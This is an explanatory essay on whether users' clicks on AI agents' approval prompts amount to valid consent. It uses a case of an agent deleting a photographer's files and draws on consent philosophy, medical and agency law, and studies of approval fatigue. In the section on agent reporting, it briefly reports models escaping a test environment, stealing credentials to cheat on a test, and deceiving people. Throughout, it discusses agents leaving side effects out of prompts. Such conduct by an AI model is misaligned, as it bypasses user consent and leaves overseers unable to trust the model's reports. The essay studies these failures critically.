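It is less clear whether she validly consented to deleting the other 1,110 files. Dougherty's test is whether she would go along with the event, and it makes better sense to apply it to each file than to the whole deletion. Otherwise, a single protected picture would invalidate her consent to all of it, even though she had no objection to losing the real spares.

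In the second version, it is reasonable to say that Dana's consent was valid if nobody deceived her. She took the prompt to be offering to remove pictures that no one would miss, and those 90 were spare in that sense too because she was about to replace everything on the site. But it is hard to know that she would have approved if she had been told. The company has an interest in saying she would have, and her own memory may be affected by how things turned out. The best evidence comes from before she clicked, such as a message to her web designer about the new pictures.

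If the agent had told her that the website used none of the files, and she had relied on that, her consent would be valid under Dougherty's test but not under the causal test, even though she lost nothing she wanted to keep. The causal test seems to give the right result, because she never decided whether to take down the pictures. But she would have much less to complain about than in the first version, and little reason to want the deletion undone.

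In the first version of the case, Dana gave no instruction. Suppose she would have refused if the prompt had mentioned the website. Then the fact mattered to her decision on any reasonable test. On Dougherty's 2013 view, and on Taylor's, that is enough to invalidate her consent to losing those pictures. On Bromwich and Millum's view, whether her consent is valid also depends on what the party asking for her approval knew and had a duty to tell her.

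## Decide who should have disclosed the side effect

Suppose Dana's click covered the 90 pictures on her website, but she would have refused if the prompt had mentioned them. Whether the company had her permission may then depend on what it owed her.

### Duty-first and awareness-first approaches

Dougherty calls a theory duty-first if it begins with what the person asking for consent owes the person giving it, such as not lying about or hiding certain things. Someone who breaks one of these duties doesn't get valid consent. An awareness-first theory begins with what the person giving consent has to be aware of. If she is unaware of it, her consent is invalid, whatever the reason for her ignorance. Such a theory can also explain duties to disclose as duties to give others the awareness that valid consent requires.

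Suppose the agent found the links between the 90 files and the website, and left them out of the prompt. On an awareness-first theory, Dana's consent is invalid if the website is something she had to know about. Her consent is probably also invalid on a duty-first theory, but only if the company had a duty to do more than avoid deceiving her. Otherwise, the company might say that it had merely kept quiet, since concealing something is different from deceiving someone about it. Dougherty points out that he is concealing his address from his readers without deceiving them.

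Now suppose the prompt included the sentence "No live page uses these files." If somebody knew this was false and meant Dana to believe it, her consent should count as invalid under both approaches. But a language model may have produced the sentence without anyone checking it, in which case nobody intended to mislead her. Her consent should still count as invalid under an awareness-first theory. To reach the same result under a duty-first theory, we need a further duty, such as a duty not to state as fact what one hasn't checked. That duty is easy to defend, because a careless assurance can do more damage than silence if it leaves Dana with no reason to look for herself.

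The two approaches give opposite verdicts if nobody could have known about the side effect. Suppose Dana's web designer had connected the site to Old Shoots through a private server that neither Dana, the agent nor the company could inspect. Her consent is valid on a duty-first theory, because nobody broke a duty, but on an awareness-first theory it is just as invalid as if the company had lied. Dougherty admits that many people will find the awareness-first verdict hard to accept. Its defenders can make it easier to accept, as Dougherty did in the case of Stalin's skis, by saying that the company isn't to blame.

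Duty-first theories have a different problem, because they need a way to identify which duties are important enough to affect consent. Dougherty notes that people bargaining over property are permitted to mislead each other to some extent. Someone leasing a car may play down her interest in it, and the owner may mislead her about the lowest price he would take, but he may not deceive her about the car's critical features. Dougherty thinks the duty to disclose comes first in medicine, since a doctor who must disclose a risk must neither lie about it nor conceal it. Dana's photographs are property, but her agent isn't bargaining with her. She relies on it to check things she hasn't checked herself, so her case is closer to the medical one.

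Dougherty allows that the approaches can be combined, since deception may spoil consent in more than one way. One combination would require a person to know a few central facts, no matter who is at fault if she doesn't, and would require others to tell her much more. Some medical ethicists defend roughly this arrangement, and English law has something similar.

### Facts the company knew or should have known

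Lazenby and Gabriel (2017) write about sex in *Permissible Secrets*, but they think their account of which facts a person is entitled to transfers easily to other settings. In their view, a person has a right to a fact if it is a deal-breaker for her, the other party knows it or is responsible for not knowing it, he has no strong enough interest in keeping it private, and she hasn't waived her right to it. Strictly speaking, her right is that he not go ahead while the fact is undisclosed, so a company that would rather not discuss the 90 files can respect Dana's rights by leaving them alone.

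Lazenby and Gabriel argue that consent can be invalid even when nobody has been deceptive. In their example, Jean-Luc is unwilling to sleep with anyone who isn't a Mormon, and he wrongly believes that Ikuyo is one. Ikuyo didn't cause his mistake, but she learns all this from a friend, says nothing, and has sex with him. She hasn't deceived him, but he has a serious complaint. Similarly, if the company knew that Dana was counting on the trash, it couldn't excuse itself by saying she had made the mistake on her own.

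They also reject the view that the mere existence of a deal-breaker is enough. In one case, doctors have told Erik that he is permanently infertile. His condition then reverses, which he has no way of knowing, and he has sex with Frida, who would have refused if she had thought she might conceive. Lazenby and Gabriel find it implausible that Erik has seriously wronged her. The view also has the odd implication that if a woman has an infection she doesn't know about, and would not have sex if she did, her partner wrongs her by sleeping with her.

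*Elusive Consent*, by contrast, holds that consent can be invalid simply because the person giving it doesn't know a deal-breaking fact. In its example, a person doesn't validly consent to sex with someone who, unknown to her, has a sexually transmitted infection, even if she never said that this would matter to her. But this only shows that she doesn't have to state her objection in advance. Since the other person may know about the infection, the example doesn't show that consent fails when neither party could have known. Lazenby and Gabriel are therefore more convincing about Dana and the private server.

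*Elusive Consent* is more helpful on what to disclose. It requires whoever receives consent to have a justified belief that the other person would still agree given everything the act involves. The recipient has to consider conventional objections, but can ignore unusual ones until the circumstances, or something the person says, make them relevant. When more is at stake, the recipient has to take more remote possibilities seriously. For example, a photographer's objection to losing published work is conventional, but the recipient could ignore the possibility that she wants to keep exactly 1,200 files because the number is lucky, unless she has mentioned it.

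The company can't excuse itself by saying that Dana asked no questions. Lazenby and Gabriel think that someone who doesn't ask gives up her right only to facts that the other party couldn't reasonably be expected to see as important. For example, Miranda would refuse to sleep with anyone who went to a private school, but she doesn't ask Liam about his education, and he does nothing wrong by not mentioning it. Katie doesn't ask Julia whether she is married, but Julia should have told her. The website is much more like Julia's marriage than Liam's schooling.

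In Dana's case, somebody probably could have checked the website and nobody did. Lazenby and Gabriel treat culpable ignorance as a kind of non-disclosure. In their example, Mary agrees to sex on condition that Nigel uses effective protection, and he doesn't notice that his condom is out of date. They say her consent is invalid because he should have checked. In their view, what someone should have foreseen depends on his capacities, so a company whose agent can compare 1,200 files with a website in seconds has less excuse than a tired human assistant. But Mary's case doesn't prove that negligence invalidates consent. She had made effective protection a condition, so she never agreed to sex without it, however careful Nigel was.

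### Why people should be told more than they must understand

In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) reject what they call the standard view, that for a person's consent to be valid, she must understand everything that others must disclose to her. This view seems to follow from the obvious reason for telling people things, which is so that they understand them. But surveys show that many competent volunteers in medical trials don't understand key parts of what researchers have told them. Some confuse procedures done for research with treatment chosen for their own benefit. On the standard view, none of these volunteers gave valid consent.

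Their main argument compares two trials of a drug. In each, the researcher tells a volunteer that the drug has risks A and B and that there may be unknown risks, and the volunteer understands this and agrees. One researcher has disclosed every risk she knows about, but the other also knows about risk C and keeps quiet. Both volunteers understand the same things, but only the consent given to the second researcher seems invalid. So the problem can't be a lack of understanding, which supports their view that withholding a known risk invalidates consent by giving someone else control of the decision.

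Bromwich and Millum call it fraudulent disclosure when someone asking for consent voluntarily withholds or misrepresents a fact that she knows and has reason to believe would bear on the other person's decision. This applies even if she means no harm and isn't doing it to get consent. In 1963, researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients after telling them the injection was a skin test for immunity. The researchers left out the word "cancer" because they thought it would cause needless fear. Bromwich and Millum point out that this worry was evidence that the patients would have wanted to know.

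Bromwich and Millum also argue that the standard view faces a dilemma. If a volunteer has to understand every fact relevant to his decision, nobody can consent to research, since nobody knows all those facts. If he only has to understand the relevant facts that the researcher knows, then whether he knows what he is agreeing to depends on someone else's knowledge, which makes little sense. It makes more sense to treat disclosure as a separate requirement, meant to stop others from controlling his decision.

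If they are right, the company owed Dana every fact it knew and could expect to affect her decision, including the website, the trash and Omar. She didn't have to absorb all of it, but the company had to give her a fair opportunity to understand it. In one of their examples, Gabriel, an experienced volunteer, skims the start of a consent form and tells his doctor that he trusts her judgement. She is ready to explain everything in terms he can follow, but he isn't interested. They think his consent may still be valid. But a researcher who overwhelms a patient with jargon commits fraudulent disclosure, even if every word is true.

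This account is more lenient about carelessness than Lazenby and Gabriel's. If a researcher doesn't know about a risk that medical journals have widely reported, Bromwich and Millum say that she has broken a professional duty to know and has wronged the volunteer. But they say his consent may still be valid, because she gained no control over his decision. If she avoided learning about the risk because she suspected that it would matter, however, she did exercise control.

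So if the company never thought of checking websites, it was negligent, and Dana may still have consented. If it dropped the check because warnings led users to refuse, it counts as having hidden the fact. That removes the company's incentive to deliberately keep its agent ignorant. Records of how a company designed its prompts could then help decide whether its users' consent was valid, which is awkward for users, who never see those records.

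Some relevant facts are private. Suppose Omar keeps a private album that uses a few of Dana's photographs. Lazenby and Gabriel would ask whether his interest in privacy is strong enough to defeat her claim to know. Bromwich and Millum would let the company keep the details secret, but only if it told Dana that it was withholding something, so that she could decide whether to go ahead without knowing what it was. They don't extend this to secrecy agreed to for gain. A researcher has no right to sign a contract not to disclose a drug's risks. By the same reasoning, a company that had promised a supplier not to mention a tool's faults couldn't use the promise as an excuse.

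### Consent and the duty of care in English law

English law also distinguishes between not knowing what a procedure is and not knowing its risks. *Chatterton v Gerson*, a Hong Kong Polytechnic University case summary, describes a woman whose doctor operated twice on a painful scar left by a hernia operation. The operations didn't cure the pain, and she lost the feeling in her right leg and foot, and with it her mobility. She said nobody had warned her of this, and she sued for battery (touching someone without consent) and negligence (a careless breach of duty that causes harm).

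In 1981 the judge rejected the patient's claim of battery because she had known "in broad terms" what the doctor would do, and so her consent was real. Cave (2020) explains in *Valid consent to Medical Treatment* that a doctor who says nothing about a real risk can still be liable for negligence. The patient lost her negligence claim too. According to PolyU, she would have had to prove that she would have refused the operation if her doctor had warned her.

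A patient can win a battery claim without any tangible injury, because touching her without consent is itself the wrong. In negligence, she must show that the doctor's silence led to harm. Cave quotes a later case, *Shaw v Kovac* (2017), in which the Court of Appeal said that the consent of patients who would have refused if they had known the risk is "not regarded as a nullity". English courts therefore don't accept that an undisclosed deal-breaker always invalidates consent. They come closer to Bromwich and Millum's view when a doctor withholds information in bad faith, because this counts as fraud and invalidates the consent. Bromwich and Millum's test doesn't require bad faith.

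Neither kind of claim fits Dana's case exactly, because the law of battery protects bodies, not files, but the same division works for approval prompts. Dana knew in broad terms that the agent would delete photographs. If we treat the loss of website pictures as a risk of that deletion, the company breached a duty of care by not mentioning it, but her consent was still valid. If the prompt had instead said "Tidy up Old Shoots?", she would not have known even in broad terms what the agent would do, so her approval would not have been consent.

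Skipping the trash is harder to classify. The patient's numb leg was a possible result of the operation, whereas skipping the trash was certain because it was part of how the tool worked. That makes it more like a fact about the nature of the act than a risk. Similarly, a patient who agreed to have a tooth capped, and whose dentist pulled it out, would be complaining about getting a different procedure rather than about an undisclosed risk.

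The division also helps with users who don't want details. Cave says that patients may refuse to hear about risks and alternatives, but probably can't give valid consent if they refuse even the basic facts about the procedure. Similarly, Dana could tell the agent to skip the details, but it would still have to tell her that it was about to delete something.

Cave suggests that the bar courts set for consent in battery cases may be too low, and that judges may hesitate to raise it because battery can also be a crime and they don't want to apply the word to doctors who deceived nobody. That concern is about labels and punishment, so it doesn't show that a patient who knows only the broad outline of a treatment has given morally adequate consent.

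### The reasonable patient and the particular patient

If a doctor has a duty to warn, someone must decide which risks are material, or important enough to disclose. English courts long left this decision mostly to the medical profession. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor who didn't disclose a risk was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted the omission.

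In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a young man was paralysed after back surgery, and his surgeon had not mentioned the small risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court in Washington adopted the reasonable-patient test, under which a risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to attach significance to it when deciding.

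The UK Supreme Court adopted a version of it in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and just over five feet tall. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician told her that the baby was large but didn't mention this risk. The obstetrician thought that serious harm was very unlikely and that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy after losing oxygen.

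The court rejected the Bolam test for this kind of question. It said that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second condition came from an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye. The patient was already blind in the other eye and had asked anxiously about risks.

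The two tests are more alike than they seem, because the reasonable person in *Canterbury* is already in the patient's known position, which would include having only one good eye. *Montgomery*'s addition matters most when the patient's concerns are unusual. If a doctor knows that a patient dreads a minor scar that most people wouldn't mind, the doctor has to mention it under *Montgomery*. The cases differ more clearly on how to decide whether a warning would have changed the outcome. Under *Canterbury*, the test is what a prudent person would have decided, while the UK Supreme Court asked what Mrs Montgomery herself would have done.

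Losing pictures from Dana's portfolio easily meets the reasonable-person part, since almost any photographer would attach significance to it. The part about the particular person would cover an instruction she had given, such as not to touch the website. It could also cover something she said weeks earlier, if the agent keeps a memory of past sessions. A company whose software records more about Dana should be more aware of what matters to her.

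Several of the court's other points apply to software with little change:

- Professional custom doesn't settle what to disclose, so it would be no defence that other companies' prompts leave out the same facts.
- The patient doesn't have to ask. The UK Supreme Court thought it unreal to expect questions from someone who may not know that there is anything to ask about.
- Percentages alone don't decide whether a risk is material. Its nature, its effect on the patient's life and the available alternatives count too.
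- A doctor doesn't do her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely getting a signature.

The obstetrician expected women who knew about the risk to refuse a vaginal delivery, and the court took this as further evidence that she should have told them. The same reasoning applies to a developer who removes a warning because it puts users off.

The judgment concerns doctors and bodily injury, and it doesn't bind software companies. The court answered the objection that doctors don't have time to discuss every risk by saying that the law should make even hurried doctors pause. That reply is less persuasive for an agent that may ask for approval dozens of times a day. But the materiality test already avoids much of this problem, because most of an agent's actions have no side effect that a reasonable user would care about.

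### What a human agent would owe Dana

The law of agency is in some ways a closer model than the relationship between doctor and patient, because Dana's agent acts on her behalf. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law published by the American Law Institute in 2006, sets out what an agent owes his principal, the person he acts for. He must make a reasonable effort to give her facts that he knows or should know, if he has reason to know that she would want them or if they are material to his duties. She doesn't have to ask for them. He may hold back a fact if he has a stronger duty to someone else to keep it secret.

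A human assistant who noticed the website links while drawing up the list would therefore have had to tell Dana. The words "should know" also apply to an assistant who never looked, if a competent one would have. This makes agency law stricter than Bromwich and Millum's idea of fraudulent disclosure, which covers only what the person asking for consent actually knows.

The rules on consent are stricter when the agent has a conflict of interest. Suppose the agent had proposed moving Dana's photographs to a cheaper service that pays the agent's maker a commission. A human agent who did this would normally breach his duty of loyalty. Dana's consent would excuse him only if he acted in good faith, dealt fairly with her, and disclosed the material facts that he knew or should have known would affect her judgement, unless she had told him that she already knew them or didn't want to know them.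 Her consent would also have to cover a specific act, or a specified type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of his work. Dana's earlier "don't ask again" for moving files between her own folders would hardly qualify.

Ratification means approving an act after someone has done it in your name without authority. The act then has the same effect as if you had authorised it from the start. This matters for AI agents because many finish with a summary and ask the user to accept it. Suppose Dana's first click did not cover the 90 files, which is the better view. The agent deletes them, reports "Cleanup complete, 40 GB freed. Keep these changes?" and she clicks "Keep".

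Under the Restatement, a person who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts isn't bound if she was unaware that she lacked them. Dana took the summary to be complete, so she can still object when she discovers the gaps in her website. The result could be different if the summary had included the sentence "I have not checked what else used these files." She would then have known that something was missing, and the company could argue that she accepted the risk. Keren and Lev's distinction between error and suspended judgement supports a similar conclusion. In either case, her ratification can't excuse what the deletion did to Omar.

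Another legal rule is a poor fit for AI agents. When a principal deals with outsiders, the law generally treats her as having notice of material facts that her agent knew. This is fair when she chose a human agent who was supposed to keep her informed. If courts applied the rule to software, Omar could claim that Dana had notice that his files would disappear, because the information was in the text the model was working from, and she would be answerable for a fact that the approval prompt never showed her.

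### Developers, deployers and suppliers of tools

Software can't owe anybody a duty, so the duty to disclose has to fall on a person or a company. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, argues that existing agency law won't impose that duty by itself. The law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. Courts are also unlikely to treat the companies behind it as the user's agents, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. The brief treats agency law as a template for a duty that legislators or regulators would have to impose.

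They propose a duty of loyalty for developers, which train the underlying models, and deployers, which turn the models into products for users. Companies would have to disclose referral fees and similar arrangements, and get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only within the task the user delegated and would begin in sectors such as healthcare and finance, so it would not initially cover Dana's storage bill. No general federal law covers it either. They report that Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would bar agents from benefiting at the user's expense, was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

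Genasci Smith and colleagues don't think disclosure is enough, because it works only if users have the time and skill to judge what they read and an alternative if they dislike it. Users may also never see the options that the agent rejected. These are good reasons to forbid some conduct outright, such as steering customers to a worse product for a commission. They apply less to Dana, who could have understood the fact about her website at once and acted on it if she had been told.

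The brief doesn't divide the duty to disclose between developers and deployers. For side effects, it seems sensible to assign the duty for each fact to whoever can find it out and show it to the user.

| Undisclosed fact | Who can most easily know it | What that party should do |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion skips the trash | The storage service that supplies the delete tool | Say so plainly in the tool's description |
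| The website uses 90 of the files | The deployer, whose agent can examine the site before asking | Check, or tell Dana that nobody has checked |
| Omar would lose his files | The storage service, which keeps the list of people sharing the folder | Give the agent that list, so that the deployer's prompt can name him |
| The model tends to leave such facts out | The developer that trained and tested it | Warn deployers and try to correct the tendency |

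The deployer should have the main duty to disclose the side effect. It decides which actions need approval and what the prompt shows, and it asks for Dana's permission. If the storage service described its tool poorly, the deployer may have a complaint against the service, but that is a matter between the two companies. Dana shouldn't have to work out which company was at fault, just as a patient doesn't have to find out whether the surgeon or the drug manufacturer wrote a misleading leaflet.

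The philosophers' examples involve one person who both knows the fact and asks for consent, but in a large company these may be different people. One engineer may know that the tool deletes files permanently while another, who designs the approval prompt, doesn't. If a fact counted as known only when the person asking knew it, a company could escape the duty to disclose by dividing up the work. A fairer rule would treat the company as knowing whatever its staff know through their jobs, along with whatever was in the model's working text when it wrote the prompt.

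That solution doesn't help if Dana installs a free, openly published agent on her own computer, because she is then the deployer. The people who published the code still shouldn't mislead her about what it does. But they can't examine her website or know that Omar exists, so their duty can hardly go beyond honest documentation and sensible default settings.

### Whether agents report what they do

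A deployer might try to meet its duty by showing the user the model's own description of each action, which is reasonable only if those descriptions are reliable. Genasci Smith and colleagues collect evidence from 2025 and 2026 that gives some reason to doubt their reliability, though most of it concerns what agents did rather than how they described it.

The brief's example of a company's silence is Amazon. In April 2025, Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other shops' websites without the customer leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026, it folded this into "Alexa for Shopping", which uses the customer's shopping history to make recommendations. According to the brief, Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its profits and advertisers influence the results. This shows that Amazon has an incentive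 to steer customers and discloses little about whether it does, but not that the agent has steered anyone.

The brief also cites evidence from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on the test. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that agents it was testing had gone beyond what the tests allowed, including by trying to deceive real people.

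These tests put agents in unusual situations, under pressure that an agent tidying a photo folder doesn't face, and they don't measure how often agents leave side effects out of approval prompts. But they suggest that a deployer who can check for a side effect shouldn't rely on the model's account of it. Ordinary software can read whether a deletion skips the trash and how many people share the folder, so the deployer can display both whatever the model writes. Finding the website takes more work, because someone has to think of looking for it.

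Genasci Smith and colleagues also want Congress to make companies report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. These would include unauthorised actions, financial damage and major harmful departures from a user's instructions. Regulators could use the reports to identify agents that regularly omit information, but the reports would come too late for Dana, who needed to know about the website before she pressed the button.

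## Check whether the user could understand the request and refuse it

Suppose the company had disclosed the side effects, and Dana's prompt had continued, "This skips the trash. Your website uses 90 of these files." If she approved, she might have read the warning and accepted the consequences, or she might have pressed the button without looking, as she had thirty times already that morning. The company would have recorded the same click either way. Disclosure gives a user the chance to understand a request, but her click doesn't show whether she understood it, or was able to.

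### How software practitioners handle permission requests

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and the other eight hadn't noticed agents asking for any. The interviewees worked in five countries, mostly for large companies, and two-thirds used Claude Code.

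Of the 107 respondents, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully. A third said they skim them, about as many said they check which file the request names, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

They do check some requests more carefully than others. About three-quarters look harder at a request to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6 percent look harder at an unexpected one. Nearly all are more willing to let an agent read something than change it, and 23.4 percent would never let one delete files. So a prompt like Dana's, which opens with the word "Delete", would probably get more attention than most if the user reads that word.

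Users pay less attention to requests when they are short of time, trust the agent or are tired of being asked. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another, with three hours left before a deadline, stops reading the agent's work and just tests whether it runs. In the survey, 31.8 percent said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. That is often sensible, but renaming files correctly all morning doesn't show that an agent can identify the pictures a website needs. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but found that the requests were much alike and "stopped caring".

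These are self-reports, and *Let the Agent Do It?* gives some reason to think people overrate themselves. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described their understanding as partial or absent. People who volunteer for a study of permissions may also care about them more than most. Dana, a photographer, can't be expected to do better than professionals who read commands as part of their job.

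*Let the Agent Do It?* summarises earlier research in which people paid limited attention to the permissions that Android phone apps requested and often didn't understand them. Studies of browser warnings found that a warning's appearance changes how people respond, and that people notice a warning less after seeing it repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. An agent's requests are in one respect harder to judge than a phone app's. An app asks for the camera or the contact list, while an agent may ask to run a command it has just written, so the user has to work out what the command does and whether it suits the task.

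### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of plans.

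Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study of agent autonomy, new users let the agent approve everything for itself in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users do so in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Some of them have presumably stopped approving each step because they would rather watch the work and step in when it goes wrong.

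Anthropic published the 97 percent figure in a post arguing that its own automated reviewer should replace the prompts, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. The company concedes that most requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex, which the rate alone can't show.

### Why a high approval rate does not show inattention

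Suppose 2 in every 100 requests would do harm that a careful reader could spot. A user who reads everything and makes no mistakes approves 98 percent of requests, while a user who approves every request without reading it approves 100 percent. These rates differ by only two percentage points, so small errors can easily hide the difference.

They can even remove it. In the table, both users receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and approve 97 percent. The attentive user refuses all 20 harmful requests and, being a little overcautious, 10 harmless ones. The inattentive user refuses 30 at random.

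| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 | 970 |
| Harmful requests refused | 20 | 0.6 on average |
| Harmless requests refused | 10 | 29.4 on average |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 | 19.4 on average |

The two differ in which requests they refuse, and an outsider can see the difference only by knowing which requests were harmful. Researchers can get this knowledge by planting some harmful requests themselves.

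Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid participants would refuse a dangerous request. They believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 participants (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

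If someone who refuses 13.6 percent of harmful requests received the 1,000 requests in the table, she would stop about 3 of the 20 harmful ones and approve the other 17. Her approval of a request would be almost no evidence that the request is harmless. Even if she never refused a harmless request, her approval would lower the chance that a given request is harmful only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent.

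The result may not carry over to people working on their own files. The testers were in an environment built for the study and had nothing to lose, which could have made them careless, though they also knew someone was evaluating them. Fatigue may explain the drop over a session, but it can't be the main reason testers approved the dangerous command, because about five in six did so even when they saw it early. Many may not have recognised it as dangerous.

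People do much better in some settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group had to approve or deny every action, each described in plain language. This group approved 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and 40.3 percent of the extra ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

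This group approved roughly 73 percent of all requests. If only 2 requests in 100 had gone beyond the task, and the group had approved each kind at the same rate as in the experiment, it would have approved 93 percent, the same as Anthropic's earlier figure for Claude Code. So people can approve more than 90 percent of requests and still refuse most of what they didn't ask for.

Three differences might explain the contrast between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions instead of commands, they had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions deserved a second look. What the screen shows may matter a lot, which is why *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval interfaces. Extra actions also aren't always harmful. Someone who approves the lounge pass may just want to sit in the lounge,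 in which case her click is valid consent to something new.

Asking less often didn't make people stricter, however. Another group in the experiment first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. When a rule triggered a prompt about an action that went beyond the task, they approved the action 66.8 percent of the time. Yan warns against attributing this to the rules alone, since people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, and those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. People who have written rules may also feel protected by them.

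### Approving a plan before it runs

A plan gives the user more to read than a single prompt, and she sees it before the agent has done anything. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice when a plan is wrong. Each of the 248 participants worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a television repair and a trip to Japan. The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could edit the plans, while the rest had to take them as given. Independently of this, about half approved or corrected each action as the agent carried it out, and the others let it run.

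In one of the flawed plans, the user had asked for two currency transactions and the agent put both into a single step. The software performed only one action per step, so one transaction would never happen. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, and the mistake was visible on the screen. Yet 80 to 89 percent of those who couldn't edit the plan said they trusted it to give the right result. Across the three flawed plans, the range was 79 to 97 percent.

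Being able to edit didn't make people's trust more accurate. It helped a little with the currency transactions, where 10 to 13 percent of people got the right result with editing and nobody did without it. But people also damaged good plans by editing them. On a simple task about setting alarms, the agent succeeded for 95 and 89 percent of people in the two groups that left the plan alone, and for 75 and 82 percent in the two that could change it. Editing was also tiring and frustrating, and it left people less confident.

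Approving each action helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that contradicted the instructions. The success rate rose from 6 percent or less to between 22 and 23 percent. More than three-quarters of the people who checked every step still got the wrong result, partly because some of them didn't notice the conflict.

The study by He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a simulation in which no real money moved. It also asked about trust, which isn't the same as giving permission. The result is still useful here because repetition probably hadn't made the participants inattentive. They had only six tasks and a small bonus for getting them right, and 104 of the 121 who could edit a plan did so at least once. They trusted the flawed plans because those plans looked good. One participant left most of them unchanged because "they looked fine".

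People can review plans. Claude Code's users often reject theirs, and they usually know the planned work well. That knowledge may matter more than how carefully they read. Dana could spot a plan that would delete her best portrait, but she might read "remove files with matching hashes" three times without realizing it could harm her website.

### Habit, fatigue and three ways of not reading

A habitual click is voluntary in every sense set out earlier, unless somebody has exploited the habit. A company would exploit it if it noticed that people rarely refuse requests after fifty prompts and saved its riskiest requests until then. It would be using their tiredness to steer them, much as the charity worker used Elizabeth's false belief.

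Whether the approval is uninformed depends on what the user was aware of when giving it. If the fuller prompt, with its warning about the trash and the website, is the thirty-first of the morning, the user might approve it without taking in the warning.

In one version, the previous thirty requests were all to rename files, and Dana clicks because she thinks this one is too. She and the company don't share an understanding that she is agreeing to deletion, so on Millum and Bromwich's account her click doesn't permit the company to delete anything, however clear the prompt was.

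In another case, Dana realises that she hasn't read the request but approves it anyway because the agent has been right all morning. Like Gabriel, the research volunteer who trusted his doctor, she knows she is missing information, so her ignorance doesn't necessarily invalidate her consent. But approving "whatever comes next" during a morning of renaming can hardly cover the loss of 1,200 photographs. Her approval more reasonably covers the ordinary steps of the task she thought was under way.

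The remaining version is probably common, since many practitioners check only a file name or a title. Dana reads "Delete 1,200 duplicate photos", decides it's fine, and skips the warning. She knows what kind of act she is approving. The philosophers who require only a rudimentary grasp of the act would accept her consent as informed, as long as the company took reasonable steps to tell her the rest, and the others would not. This is the only version in which "merely careless" seems the right description.

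Much then depends on which steps count as reasonable. A doctor who explains one serious risk and waits for an answer has taken reasonable steps. A company that puts the same explanation under thirty requests to rename a file has a weaker claim to have done so, because it did much to cause the inattention it now wants to hold against the user.

### Whether blame makes the consent valid

With the fuller prompt, unlike the original, Dana may be to blame for what she missed. It seems fair to blame her if she could have understood the warning, had time to read it, and had some sign that this request was unlike the last thirty, which the word "Delete" provides.

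How much she is to blame also depends on why she missed it. A user who approves by default, knowing that her agent can delete things, has chosen to run the risk. Someone whose attention fades over a long morning hasn't, though she may have noticed she was tired and carried on. It is hard to blame the participants who trusted the currency plan at all, because they looked at it and it seemed right. An employer who sets a three-hour deadline for work that takes a day to check shares the blame.

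Suppose Dana was careless and deserves blame for it. The best argument that this makes her consent valid is that other people have to be able to rely on a person's approval. Contract law generally holds people to documents they signed without reading. If it didn't, a user could approve everything, keep the results she liked and disown the rest. The company can't know what she was thinking, and it is hard to know what it could rely on besides her approval.

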